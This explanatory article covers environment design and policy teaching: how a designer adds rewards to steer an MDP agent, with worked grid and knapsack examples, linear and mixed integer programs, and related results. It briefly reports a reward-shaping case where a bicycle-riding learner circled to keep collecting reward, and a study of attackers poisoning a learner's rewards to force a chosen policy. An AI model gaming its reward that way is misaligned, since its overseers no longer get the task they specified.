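# Environment design and policy teaching: inducing behaviour by changing an agent's environment or rewards

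## What are environment design and policy teaching?

Environment design is the problem of getting an agent to behave in a desired way by making limited changes to its surroundings, when nobody can order it to. The agent may be a person, a firm or a machine. Policy teaching is a form of the problem in which the changes are extra rewards and the agent plans a sequence of actions. The computer scientists Haoqi Zhang, David Parkes and Yiling Chen, then all at Harvard, set out both problems in a few papers in 2008 and 2009.

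*Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) uses the example of a child walking home from school on a four-by-four grid. The school is in the top left corner, home is in the bottom right, a park is two squares east of the school, and every other square is road. At each step the child can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay put. He likes getting home, but he also enjoys the park, dislikes the road, and cares more about what happens soon than later. Left to himself, he walks to the park and stays there. His parents want him to come home, preferably without stopping at the park.

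The child alone decides where he walks. His parents can only watch what he does and, within limits, make some squares more attractive, for instance by allowing more television at home or giving him money for a snack on the way. From here on, the child is the *agent* and the parents are the *designer* (called the "interested party" in the original papers).

Many other pairs fit the description, such as a teacher with gold stars and a careless student, or a network operator who can adjust bandwidth but can't tell users where to send their traffic. The reason for the unwanted behaviour differs from case to case. A companion paper, *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), lists several. A student may care less than the teacher about getting the right answer, may not know the technique the problem needs, or may never get a chance to take part in class.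 Gold stars address the first of these but do little for the other two, which is one reason to consider changes to the environment in general and not only to rewards.

### The agent's problem: Markov decision processes

To predict what a snack will do, the parents need a model of how the child decides. Zhang and Parkes use the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty that came out of operations research in the 1950s. An MDP has five ingredients:

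- a set of *states*, the situations the agent can be in (here, the squares);
- a set of *actions* (the four moves, and staying put);
- a *transition function* P(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a *reward function* R(s), a number for how much the agent likes spending one step in state s;
- a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards: a reward one step away counts γ times its face value, a reward two steps away γ² times, and so on.

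The word "Markov" refers to the transition function. What happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the child reached the square.

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, including states the agent never expects to visit. "Go to the park and stay" is therefore shorthand for sixteen instructions, one per square. Each policy has a *value function*, the expected sum of discounted rewards that the agent collects by following the policy from a given state:

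Vπ(s) = R(s) + γ · Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · Vπ(s′), with the sum running over all states s′.

The value of a state is the reward for being there now plus the discounted value of the state the policy leads to next. This definition is recursive, but with finitely many states it is a set of linear equations with exactly one solution. The Q function gives the value of taking action a now and following π from then on. An *optimal policy* picks an action with the highest Q value in every state, so the agent can't gain by deviating. Zhang and Parkes assume that the agent finds and follows such a policy.

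A short calculation explains why the child stays in the park. In this example, he gets a reward of 1 for each step spent in the park and 1.5 for reaching home, values from the middle of the ranges that Zhang and Parkes used in their simulations. The discount factor is 0.7, as in their simulations, and for simplicity the road and the school give no reward. Once he arrives at the park, staying there forever is worth 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + …, or about 3.33. The park is two steps from school, so at the school gate this plan is worth 0.49 × 3.33, or about 1.63. Home is six steps away, and he collects its reward only once because the walk then ends. Passing through the park and going home is worth 0.49 for the one step in the park plus 0.18 for home, or about 0.67 in total, so given his preferences he is right to stay in the park.

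### Adding rewards

Policy teaching changes only the reward function in this model, leaving the states, actions and transitions as they were. The designer chooses an *incentive function* Δ, which adds a reward Δ(s) to each state, and the agent then plans as if its reward function were R + Δ.

With the numbers above, if the parents put the whole incentive on the home square, the child leaves the park once the bonus exceeds about 8.2, more than five times what getting home is worth to him on its own. The bonus must be that large because he discounts it over the four steps from the park to home, while he gets the park's reward immediately.

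The 2008 papers call an incentive function *admissible* if it includes no punishments (Δ(s) is never negative) and stays within a budget Dmax. The budget limits the expected discounted total of the incentives, counted from the start state while the agent follows the intended policy. The parents' bonus arrives six steps after school, so after discounting, a bonus of 8.3 uses slightly less than 1 unit of the budget. The paper with the child example also caps the incentive on any single state. A policy is *teachable* if some admissible incentive function makes it optimal for the agent.

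The parents can't teach every behaviour they would like. The route home through the park is as long as the shortest routes around it, so however large the bonus at home, the child has no reason to skip the park. To get him to avoid it, his parents would also have to place a bonus on another road, but he may then stand there to collect it again. In their simulations, Zhang and Parkes set the budget so that "visit the park, then come home" was teachable and "come straight home" rarely was.

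The two 2008 papers give the designer different aims. In the paper with the child, the designer has its own reward function, G, and wants the agent to follow whichever teachable policy scores highest on G. In the companion paper, the designer wants the agent to follow a specific *target policy*. The second problem is much easier to solve, because when the designer knows the agent's rewards, a linear program (an optimisation problem with only linear terms, which standard software solves quickly) can find the smallest incentives needed.

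### The general framework

The basic idea doesn't require a grid, or even an MDP. In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (2009), Zhang, Chen and Parkes restated the problem in terms of six components and illustrated them with a "Web 2.0" site, one that depends on its users for content. The table shows their website example alongside policy teaching, with the agent model split into its two halves.

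| Component | The website | Policy teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The site | The states, actions, transitions and existing incentives |
| Agent model: parameters | The user's preferences over the site's modules; the time the user has to spend online | The agent's own reward function R |
| Agent model: decision function | Act on the site so as to maximise utility | Follow an optimal policy |
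| Environment change | Add, remove or move modules in the interface | Add the incentive function Δ |
| Admissibility condition | Stay within the template; keep the main components | No punishments; stay within the budget |
| Environment transition function | How the interface changes | R becomes R + Δ in the agent's planning |
| Goal function | Value from the user being on the site and contributing content | Value from the agent following the target policy, or the designer's own score for the policy |

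The *agent model* separates what the agent wants and can do (the parameters, written θ) from how it turns this into behaviour (the decision function, written f). Given θ and an environment, f returns the set of decisions the agent might make, because the agent may be indifferent between several options. The agent chooses among these by a tie-breaking rule that the designer doesn't know, so Zhang and colleagues have the designer plan for the worst of the tied options.

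The decision function f also doesn't have to describe a perfect reasoner, since it can include the agent's computational limits. But the framework requires that the designer knows f and that f stays fixed. This might be a mild requirement for a program running on a robot, but it is a strong one for a person browsing a website, because it is only an assumption that users maximise utility.

The *admissibility condition* can depend on what the agent does in response. For example, a discount on a product nobody buys costs the shop nothing, so whether an offer fits the budget depends partly on what customers buy. Making no change is always admissible.

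The *environment transition function* takes the current environment and a change proposed by the designer, and returns the modified environment. It is different from the transition function P inside an MDP, which describes how the world changes when the agent acts. Zhang and colleagues assume that the environment transition function is deterministic and that the designer knows it, so a redesigned page comes out as its designer intended.

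The *goal function* measures the value of the result to the designer. In its most general form, it depends on the agent's decision, the change that induced it (which may be costly), the environment, and the agent's own parameters. Including the agent's parameters allows for an altruistic designer, such as a teacher who wants what is best for the student by the student's own standards. For most of the paper, Zhang and colleagues use a simpler goal function that depends only on the decision and the change.

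In this framing, policy teaching is the case of environment design in which the agent solves an MDP and the designer can change only the rewards. Zhang and Parkes had already considered a wider case in their companion paper of 2008, where an admissible change could alter the MDP's states, actions and transitions as well as its rewards. This would let a designer build a fence around the park, for example.

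### Two meanings of "static"

Both frameworks assume a *static agent*, which has fixed preferences and a fixed decision rule. It responds to the current environment, without learning and without anticipating the designer's next change.

The 2009 framework paper uses the word in a different sense. In its "static formulation", the designer already knows the agent's parameters, while in its "dynamic formulation", the designer does not fully know them. In the static formulation, the parents know exactly how much the child likes the park, so they can work out the right bonus once. In the dynamic formulation, they have to try a bonus, see where he goes, and revise their guess about his preferences. The agent stays the same in both formulations, but in the dynamic one the designer's knowledge changes, and the environment changes with it.

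Other authors use "static" to describe the agent. Reddi and Brunskill, in *Incentive Decision Processes*, study a principal who offers incentives to an agent whose preferences are "hidden and static", meaning that the principal can't see them and they don't change. Under the 2009 paper's definitions, that would be a dynamic problem. From here on, "static" describes the agent.

### Neighbouring problems

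Economists have studied how to influence self-interested agents for a long time, and two of their theories come close to environment design.

In mechanism design, a central authority writes the rules of a game so that the outcome is good even though the players have private information. In an auction, for example, bidders report what an item is worth to them, and the auctioneer's rule decides who gets it. In environment design, the agent reports nothing and makes its own decisions. The designer learns about the agent's preferences only by watching how it behaves as the environment changes, a procedure that Zhang and Parkes call active indirect elicitation. They chose it because a designer who can't dictate the agent's actions probably can't make it fill in a long questionnaire either.

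Principal-agent theory is closer still. A principal, such as an employer, offers a contract that brings the agent's interests into line with its own. Much of the theory concerns hidden actions. For example, an employer who sees sales figures but not the effort behind them has to reward sales in the hope of encouraging effort. Zhang and colleagues mostly avoid this difficulty by assuming that the designer observes what the agent does. Their designer doesn't know the agent's preferences, but repeated interaction helps it cope with that. They also allow changes that don't involve money.

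It is unclear how much of this contrast survives, because the difference over hidden actions is one of emphasis and later papers do not keep the fields separate. In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024), a principal offers an additional reward to an agent in an MDP, and the agent selfishly picks the policy that maximises the sum of the original and offered rewards. This is the set-up of policy teaching under a name from economics. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a different distinction between environment design and mechanism design from Zhang and Parkes. It defines environment design as restructuring the environment and mechanism design as setting the rules of the game, and it classes a method that steers one chosen member of a team as mechanism design. An added reward could fit either definition. The labels are therefore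 a poor guide to which results apply to a problem, and it is safer to check who acts, who observes what, and what the designer can change.

The similar phrase "unsupervised environment design" has a different meaning in machine learning. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) use it for the automatic generation of tasks on which to train an agent.

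### Where the two problems came from

The name "policy teaching" goes back at least to Zhang's *Policy teaching* (2007), which appears to be his thesis. Much of the mathematics is older. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* described the problem of finding the reward functions that would make a given policy optimal. Policy teaching applies the same optimality conditions to the agent's present behaviour, to narrow down what its rewards could be, and to the target policy, to find what those rewards would have to become. The incentive has to make up the difference.

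The two papers by Zhang and Parkes, which cite each other, appeared in Chicago in July 2008, one at the main conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the other at a workshop on preference handling. The conference paper is mostly about policy teaching and introduces environment design at the end, as the name of a "broader agenda" of which the work was a first step. The workshop paper has environment design in its title and defines it formally, though nearly all of its results are about rewards.

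Two more papers followed in 2009, with Chen as a third author. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, developed the version with a target policy. They extended it to designers who see, or care about, only part of the agent's behaviour, and began to study agents that act strategically. The framework paper was more general. It defined the six components without assuming an MDP, and applied them to an agent that solves a linear program, choosing how much of each activity to do at the lowest total cost while the designer adjusts some of the costs.

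The research agenda Zhang and Parkes set out in 2008 was wider than anything in these four papers. It included settings with several designers whose aims conflict, groups of agents, or agents that are still learning, as well as physical changes such as replacing a wall with a door. The 2009 framework allows such physical changes, but it still has only one designer and one agent, and the way the agent makes decisions never changes.

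## How can rewards make a known agent follow a chosen policy?

Even if the parents know exactly how much the child likes each square, they still have to work out how much reward to add to which squares. Zhang and Parkes solve this with the optimality condition from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). An observer normally uses this condition to infer what rewards could explain somebody's behaviour.

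### Which rewards make a policy optimal?

Ng and Russell gave the condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The condition is easiest to write with matrices. R is a column of rewards, one per state, and V is the matching column of values. Row s of the matrix Pπ gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes action π(s) in state s. The matrix Pa gives these probabilities when the agent takes action a in every state. The derivation has four steps.

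1. In this notation, the definition of a policy's value is V = R + γPπV. Collecting the V terms gives (I − γPπ)V = R, where I is the identity matrix.
2. Because γ is less than 1, the matrix I − γPπ has an inverse, so V = (I − γPπ)⁻¹R. The inverse equals I + γPπ + γ²Pπ² + …, which means that the formula simply adds up the discounted rewards step by step.
3. A policy is optimal if the agent can't gain in any state by switching to another action once and then returning to the policy. In state s, the policy's own action is worth R(s) + γ(PπV)(s), and the alternative a is worth R(s) + γ(PaV)(s). The agent gets R(s) for being in the state whatever it does next, so R(s) cancels. Dividing by γ leaves PπV ≥ PaV.
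4. Putting in the formula for V from step 2 gives the result:

(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The inequality must hold in every row, so there is one constraint for each state-action pair. These are the IRL constraints. The matrices depend only on the transitions and the policy, so R is the only unknown, and the constraints are linear in R. If rewards are bounded, the solutions therefore form a convex region with flat sides, which linear programming can search.

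Some rewards that satisfy the constraints are useless, however. R = 0 satisfies all of them for every policy, as does any reward that is the same in every state. Such a reward makes all policies equally good, so the agent has no reason to choose the target policy over any other.

### The linear program

To rule out such cases, Zhang and Parkes replace the zero on the right-hand side with a small positive number ε, the *strictness margin*. With the target policy written πT, their linear program chooses an incentive Δ(s) for every state so as to minimise the expected discounted payment from the start state, VΔ(start), subject to three conditions:

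- (PπT − Pa)(I − γPπT)⁻¹(R + Δ) ≥ ε, in every state and for every action a other than the target's;
- Δ(s) ≥ 0 in every state (no punishments);
- VΔ(start) ≤ Dmax (the budget).

The payment follows the same recursion as the value function, with Δ in place of R, so VΔ = (I − γPπT)⁻¹Δ, which is also linear in Δ. A problem with 100 states and five actions has 100 unknowns and 400 strictness constraints, which is small for a linear program.

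All of this requires the target policy to be fixed in advance, so that PπT is a matrix of known numbers. If the designer also has to choose among many desirable policies, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

When the program has no solution, the designer can drop the budget condition and solve it again. If a solution now exists, the target policy requires more reward than the budget allows. If there is still no solution, no bonus of any size can induce the target policy.

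### A worked example: the park or home

A smaller version of the child's walk has only three states: the start, the park and home. From the start, the child goes to either the park or home and stays there for good. The park gives him a reward of 1 per step and home gives him 0.6 per step, whereas on the grid he collected the reward for getting home only once. The start gives no reward, and γ is 0.9.

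With a discount factor of 0.9, the park's reward of 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and home's reward of 0.6 per step is worth 6, so the child goes to the park. If the parents add a bonus δ for each step at home, home becomes worth 10 × (0.6 + δ), and the child prefers home once δ is above 0.4.

With ε = 0.1, home must be worth at least 10.1, so the smallest bonus that works is 0.41 per step. The payments begin one step after the start, so their discounted total is 0.9 × 0.41/(1 − 0.9) = 3.69. A budget of 4 covers this, but a budget of 3 allows only about 0.33 per step, and the child still goes to the park.

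The parents can't save money by moving the bonus. Their child would collect a bonus at the start whichever way he went, and a bonus at the park would make things worse.

### What the designer pays for

As ε shrinks towards zero, the cost falls towards 3.6, which is also what the child loses by switching from the park to home. At the start, the park is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to him and home is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

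The numbers match because, when the designer can't punish, the agent can always ignore the incentives and follow its old plan, which is worth at least as much as before. To adopt the target policy, the agent must therefore receive at least the difference in value between the two plans. The same holds in the previous section's grid, where a bonus of 8.2 on reaching home is worth about 0.97 after discounting, which is what the child gives up by leaving the park.

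*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* makes a related "indifference" observation. In tree-shaped decision problems, where each state has only one predecessor, an agent that receives an efficient bonus ends up exactly as well off as one that receives none. In the example, a bonus of 0.4 raises the value of home, as seen from the start, to 9, the same as the park, so it compensates the child without making him better off.

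The argument depends on punishments being banned. If the parents could fine the child 0.41 for each step in the park, the park would be worth 5.9 to him and home would be worth 6. He would go home without ever being fined, and the parents would spend nothing.

Incentives that are too small don't change the optimal policy. *IncentRL* (2026) gives a general condition for penalties. The optimal policy stays the same if the largest penalty per step, divided by 1 − γ, is smaller than the gap between the best action and the next best in every state. The same reasoning applies to bonuses. The child's gap at the start is 3.6, so the condition guarantees that any bonus below 0.36 per step will fail. The true threshold is 0.4, because the condition allows for a bonus that starts immediately and this one starts a step later. *IncentRL* also notes that the condition is useful in practice only to someone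 who knows the gap.

### How large should the margin be?

A bonus of exactly 0.4 leaves the child with a tie. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* assumes that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, so 0.4 would be enough, although it acknowledges that this assumption loses some generality. Zhang and Parkes don't assume that ties are broken this way, so they need ε.

But with a strict preference there is no cheapest incentive. Any bonus above 0.4 per step works, so there is always a smaller one that also works and costs less. The linear program gives the cheapest incentive for the chosen ε, but its cost only approximates the lower limit of 3.6. Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Game Changer Problem*, make this criticism of earlier linear programs for redesigning games. They avoid the difficulty by assuming that rewards come from a finite list, such as grades or whole coins,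 so that "strictly better" means "at least one level up". If the parents could pay only in multiples of 0.1 per step, the cheapest bonus that works would be 0.5, at a cost of 4.5, and no ε would be needed.

A larger margin also protects the designer against mistakes about the agent's rewards. In the example, each unit of ε adds 0.9 to the reward the designer must provide, so the margin of 0.1 adds 0.09. An error of one per cent is enough to remove this margin. If the park is really worth 1.01 per step to the child, and not 1, its total value is 10.1 and the tie returns.

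The agent may also make mistakes. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an agent that only approximately maximises its reward, such as one that sometimes takes a worse action, but less often the more reward it would lose. If the designer's best incentives lie in the interior of the region where the intended response is optimal, they also withstand small departures from perfect planning that the designer did not model. In the child's case the edge of that region is at 0.4, which is an argument for offering a somewhat larger reward.

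### Policies that state rewards cannot enforce

Some policies have no strict solution, whatever the budget. Zhang and Parkes give the example of a problem with two states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Suppose the states are the park and home, and the parents want the child to stay wherever he is. He strictly prefers staying in the park only if being there is worth more than being at home, and strictly prefers staying at home only if the opposite is true. Both can't hold, so at best the two are equal and he is indifferent between staying and moving.

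"Always move" fails for the same reason. Of the four possible policies, rewards can strictly incentivise only "end up in the park" and "end up at home". Rewards on states also cannot create a strict preference between two actions with identical effects, so the park and home in the three-state example must have only one action each.

Attaching rewards to state-action pairs solves this, because the parents can then reward *staying at home* and not merely *being at home*. Every policy then has a reward function that strictly supports it, namely one that gives the same positive reward to each pair that matches the policy and nothing to the others. With a reward of 1 for staying and γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 10, while moving once and then staying is worth 9. Zhang and Parkes note that their results also hold for such rewards.

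Rewarding state-action pairs can also cost less than rewarding states. Suppose the child starts at home, can move back and forth, and has the same preferences as before (1 for each step in the park and 0.6 for each step at home). To keep him at home with a bonus on the home state, the parents must pay 0.4 per step, or 4 in total, although he loses only 3.6 by staying. The extra 0.4 is the first payment, which he receives for being at home even if he is about to leave. If the parents pay only for the decision to stay, 0.36 per step makes him indifferent between staying and leaving, and the total is 3.6. (They must also promise him 0.36 for leaving the park, in case he is ever there, but they never have to pay it.) The agent's loss is always a lower limit on the cost, but a designer who can reward only states may be unable to reach it.

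### Reward shaping has the opposite aim

People who train learning programs also add rewards, usually to speed up learning. This is called reward shaping. It isn't meant to change the final behaviour, but it easily can. In a well-known case from the 1990s, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for progress towards its goal, and learned to ride in circles because it collected the reward again on every lap.

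Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a safe form of shaping in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The trainer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent goes from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses it when it moves back, so a lap of the circle earns nothing. More precisely, in the discounted sum of these rewards over an endless path, every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(start) remains. Every policy's value changes by that same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng and his colleagues also proved a converse: an added reward that doesn't have this form will change the optimal policy in some environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and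 Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extended the result by identifying all the reward transformations that preserve optimal policies in a given task.

Such a reward is useless to the parents. Suppose they give home a potential of 100 and everywhere else a potential of zero. The child receives 0.9 × 100 = 90 for setting off home, but each step he then spends there brings him 90 − 100 = −10. The discounted total of those losses is exactly 90, which cancels the initial reward, so he still goes to the park. Policy teaching has to change the ranking of the policies, so its incentives can't consist of potential-based terms alone.

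Wu, Li and Luo (2019) draw this contrast in *Transforming Policy via Reward Advancement*, then solve a version of policy teaching for an agent that chooses partly at random. The agent takes each action with probability proportional to e^Q, so it favours actions with higher Q values. In their example, an agent with equal Q values for two actions picks each half of the time, and reducing the reward for the second by 1 shifts the split to 73 and 27 per cent. Ties are harmless for this sort of agent, so no margin is needed, but no finite reward will make it follow a policy without exception.

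Wu and colleagues found that infinitely many reward functions produce any given split. These functions differ by a term β(s), a potential with its sign reversed, which the designer can choose freely for each state. Changing β(s) changes what the designer pays but not what the agent does. Without a limit on β(s), the designer could lower its cost indefinitely by charging the agent more and more to take part, so Wu and colleagues set a minimum on what the agent receives. Zhang and Parkes prevent the same problem by banning punishments.

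### Ruling out actions

The designer often doesn't need the agent to follow one particular policy. The parents, for example, may accept any route that keeps the child off a busy road. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies a designer who rules out certain actions in certain states and accepts any policy that avoids them. "Admissible" in the title describes the agent's policies, but Zhang and Parkes use the word for the designer's incentives. Policies that avoid the ruled-out actions are therefore called *permitted* here.

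A policy is permitted if it takes only permitted actions in the states it actually reaches. The agent may adopt any deterministic policy whose score under the new rewards is within ε of the best, where the score is the expected discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ. The designer has to make sure that all of these near-optimal policies are permitted. Within that limit, it minimises

‖R̂ − R‖₂ − λ · (score of the agent's policy under the original rewards),

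assuming that the agent picks the worst near-optimal policy from the designer's point of view. R is the original reward function and R̂ is the new one. The first term measures how far the designer has moved the rewards: square the change to each state-action pair, add up the squares, and take the root. The second term is there because the original rewards still describe the task the designer wants done, and λ sets how much this matters compared with the cost of the changes.

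This definition of cost differs from Zhang and Parkes's. There is no budget, the designer may lower rewards as well as raise them, and a change counts towards the cost even if the agent never collects the reward. It suits someone editing a machine's reward function better than a parent handing out snacks.

The problem is easy when actions don't affect what happens next. Suppose the child chooses each evening between television, drawing and the piano, worth 10, 6 and 3 to him, and his parents want to rule out television with ε = 1. Drawing must end up worth 1 more than television, so the parents have to close a gap of 5. Raising drawing alone to 11 would be a change of size 5. The formula from Banihashem and colleagues splits the change evenly, raising drawing to 8.5 and lowering television to 7.5. The size of this change is only about 3.5, because squaring penalises one large change more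 than two small ones. Drawing is both the permitted activity he likes best and the one that takes the smallest change to promote, so the designer faces no trade-off.

In general the two differ, and Banihashem and colleagues prove that even approximating the lowest cost is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of √((|S|·|A|)^(1−p)) of the lowest cost, for any constant p between 0 and 1, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The result holds even with λ = 0, when the designer cares only about cost. The proof turns a classic puzzle into a reward design problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some of the sets in a collection of three-element sets cover every element exactly once.

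The designer's problem is harder when any policy that uses only permitted actions will do than when the target is a single policy. A list of permitted actions can allow exponentially many policies, and the designer has to find which one can be enforced at the lowest cost. For a single policy, Banihashem and colleagues have an efficient method that provably comes close to the lowest cost. They therefore replace the original problem with a search over pairs, each consisting of a permitted policy and a reward function that enforces it. The new problem is just as hard to solve exactly but easier to analyse, and its lowest cost exceeds that of the original by at most (ε/μ)·√(|S|·|A|), where μ is the smallest share of discounted time that any policy spends in a state it reaches.

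They also bound the designer's total loss, K, which is the cost of changing the rewards plus λ times the score lost compared with the best unrestricted policy. If g is the gap in score between the best policy and the best permitted policy, then

(λ + (1 − γ)/2) · g ≤ K ≤ (λ + 1/μ) · g + (ε/μ)·√(|S|·|A|).

The left-hand side means that the quantity being bounded is large whenever the forbidden behaviour matters a lot to the agent's score. The right-hand side is much less informative. With λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and μ = 0.01, the lower bound is 1.05g and the upper bound is 101g plus the last term. A second pair of bounds replaces g with q. Each permitted policy has a largest loss in Q value from any one action, and q is the smallest of these losses across the permitted policies. The multipliers of q are λμ + (1 − γ)/2 and λ + √|S|, and the last term is the same. For 25 states and the same values as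 before, the multipliers are 0.06 and 6, so the upper bound is again about a hundred times the lower one.

In practice, Banihashem and colleagues use a local search. It starts from the best permitted policy, tries forbidding one of that policy's actions, finds the best policy that remains, and switches to it if the objective improves. They tested the search on three small navigation problems against three simpler methods. The first enforces the best permitted policy, the second enforces the policy behind q, and the third enforces the best unrestricted policy. The table omits the third method because its policy takes forbidden actions in all three problems. The figures are objective values with λ = 1, and lower is better.

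| Environment | Best permitted policy | Policy with smallest Q loss | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action hacking | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the grass and mud environment, the agent likes walking on grass that the designer wants to protect. The best permitted policy takes a detour to the same goal, while the local search sends the agent to a different goal, which brings in less reward but requires a smaller change to the agent's rewards. In the cliff environment, where the squares along the edge are off limits, the policy with the smallest Q loss steps back and forth between the start and the square below it, so it avoids the cliff but makes no progress. The local search can't do worse than its starting point, so the first column had to be at least as high as the last. The local search also beat the second method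 in all three environments, which is stronger evidence that it works well. None of these comparisons is with the true optimum, and the method needs a table of all states and actions, which limits it to small problems.

Related papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly consider one target policy at a time. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) includes a scheme that reaches the target by eliminating actions in turn. The designer gives the worst action the lowest possible reward and every other action the highest, waits for the learner to drop the worst one, then repeats this with the next worst. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) examines when an attacker can force a learner to adopt a target policy by tampering with its rewards (reward poisoning).

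The game redesign of Han and colleagues is the closest in structure to the search over pairs. Their designer also weighs the value of each outcome against the cost of changing the rewards to bring it about. But they treat single-round games, which have few enough outcomes for the designer to list them all, compute the lowest-cost change for each, and pick the best. An MDP with 25 states and four actions in each has 4²⁵ (about 10¹⁵) policies, which is too many to list.

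## How hard is it to find the best behaviour a budget can buy?

The linear program in the previous section needs a target policy, but designers often have only a ranking of outcomes. In what Zhang and Parkes call *value-based policy teaching*, the designer looks for the teachable policy that scores highest on the designer's own reward function, G. In their simulations, for example, the parents lose between 0.5 and 1.5 for each step the child spends in the park and gain between 2 and 4 when he gets home. A policy's score, V_G(π), is its value from the start state, calculated like the agent's value but with G in place of R.

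A designer who knows the agent's rewards still can't run the linear program for every possible policy, because even a problem with 20 states and five actions has about 95 trillion policies.

### The knapsack proof

Zhang and Parkes proved that value-based policy teaching is NP-hard by showing that a fast method for it would also quickly solve the knapsack problem, which is known to be NP-hard. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items, each with its own value and weight, without exceeding a total weight limit.

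Suppose three items are worth 60, 100 and 120, weigh 10, 20 and 30, and the weight limit is 50. The best choice is the second and third items, which are worth 220 and weigh exactly 50. A natural method is to pick items in order of value per unit of weight, which is 6, 5 and 4. This takes the first two items, worth 160, and leaves 20 units of capacity, too little for the third.

To turn this into a policy teaching problem, Zhang and Parkes have the agent take or leave each item in turn. Each item has two states, one for taken and one for left, and there is also a start and an end state, so three items need eight states. Taking an item gives the agent a reward of minus its weight and the designer a reward equal to its value. All other rewards are zero. Discounting would make later items count for less, so Zhang and Parkes multiply the rewards for item i by γ⁻ⁱ. With γ = 0.9, taking the third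 item gives the agent a reward of about −41.2, which discounts to −30 at the start.

Without incentives, the agent takes nothing. To get it to take an item, the designer has to pay the item's weight, and this payment doesn't affect the agent's other choices. A budget of 50 therefore works like a weight limit of 50, and the best teachable policy is "leave, take, take".

The problem is hard because the agent must take each item whole or leave it. If it could take part of an item, picking items in order of value per unit of weight would be optimal, and would yield the first two items and two thirds of the third, worth 240 in total. But the agent's policy is deterministic, so the designer can't induce two thirds of a behaviour.

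This also means tiny changes can matter a lot. Paying exactly an item's weight leaves the agent indifferent, and this version of the problem assumes the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour. If the agent must instead strictly prefer the desired behaviour, even by a very small margin, the second and third items together cost slightly more than the budget of 50. The best affordable pair is then the first and third, worth 180.

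### Solving the problem exactly

Zhang and Parkes solve the problem with a mixed integer program, which is a linear program where some of the variables must be whole numbers. For each state s and action a, the variable X(s, a) is 1 if the agent takes a in s and 0 otherwise. Exactly one action per state has the value 1. Solving the program determines these variables and the incentives together.

The obstacle is that the designer's value in a state is the Q value of whichever action the agent takes, or V_G(s) = Σ X(s, a) · Q_G(s, a), summed over the actions. This multiplies two unknowns, which isn't allowed in a linear program. Zhang and Parkes replace it with a pair of inequalities for each action, using a large constant M:

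Q_G(s, a) − M · (1 − X(s, a)) ≤ V_G(s) ≤ Q_G(s, a) + M · (1 − X(s, a)).

If the binary variable X(s, a) is 1, the terms with M disappear and V_G(s) must equal Q_G(s, a). If it is 0, the two limits are too far apart to restrict anything.

The program uses the same method for the expected payments and for the agent's own value. For the agent's value, it also requires V(s) ≥ Q(s, a) for every action. The action with X(s, a) = 1 must then be one of the agent's best, which rules out any policy the agent would refuse to follow.

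M has to be large enough to switch a constraint off, but any larger value slows the solver down. Solvers usually begin by letting the binary variables take fractional values, which gives an optimistic estimate like the 240 in the knapsack example, and then work towards whole numbers. If M is huge, even a small fraction loosens the constraints, and the estimate is a poor guide to the true answer. For the agent's constraints, Zhang and Parkes set M to the value of receiving the highest possible reward and bonus forever, minus the value of receiving the lowest possible reward forever. With rewards between 0 and 1, bonuses of up to 1 and γ = 0.7, M is 2/0.3, or about 6.7.

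In 2008, on a desktop computer with a Pentium IV processor, problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds to solve and problems with 20 states took 4 to 7 minutes. Adding four states multiplied the time by 12 to 21, while the number of policies grew 625-fold. The program scaled much better than trying every policy, but its running time still seemed to grow exponentially. Modern hardware and solvers would be much faster, but if the time kept growing by a factor of 15 for every four states, a thousandfold speed-up would allow only about ten more states in the same time.

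### When payments count against the designer

So far, the designer gains nothing by leaving part of the budget unspent, but a firm would rather keep the money. Zhang and Parkes handle this by replacing G with G − Δ, so the designer maximises its value after payments. The mixed integer program still works, and the problem remains NP-hard. To adapt the proof, they add each item's weight to its value for the designer. The three items are then worth 70, 120 and 150 before payment, and 60, 100 and 120 after it.

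This proof still needs a budget limit. Without one, the designer would buy every item that is worth more to it than it costs. Zhang and Parkes left open how hard the problem is when payments count but there is no budget limit.

If the designer can reward state-action pairs, a short calculation shows that this case is easy. To induce a policy π, the designer can pay the agent, in each state, what it would lose by taking π's action once and then returning to its own best policy. Over the whole path, the expected discounted payments add up to V*_R − V_R(π), the agent's total loss from following π instead of its original optimal policy. If ties go the designer's way, its net value is

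V_G(π) − (V*_R − V_R(π)) = V_(G+R)(π) − V*_R.

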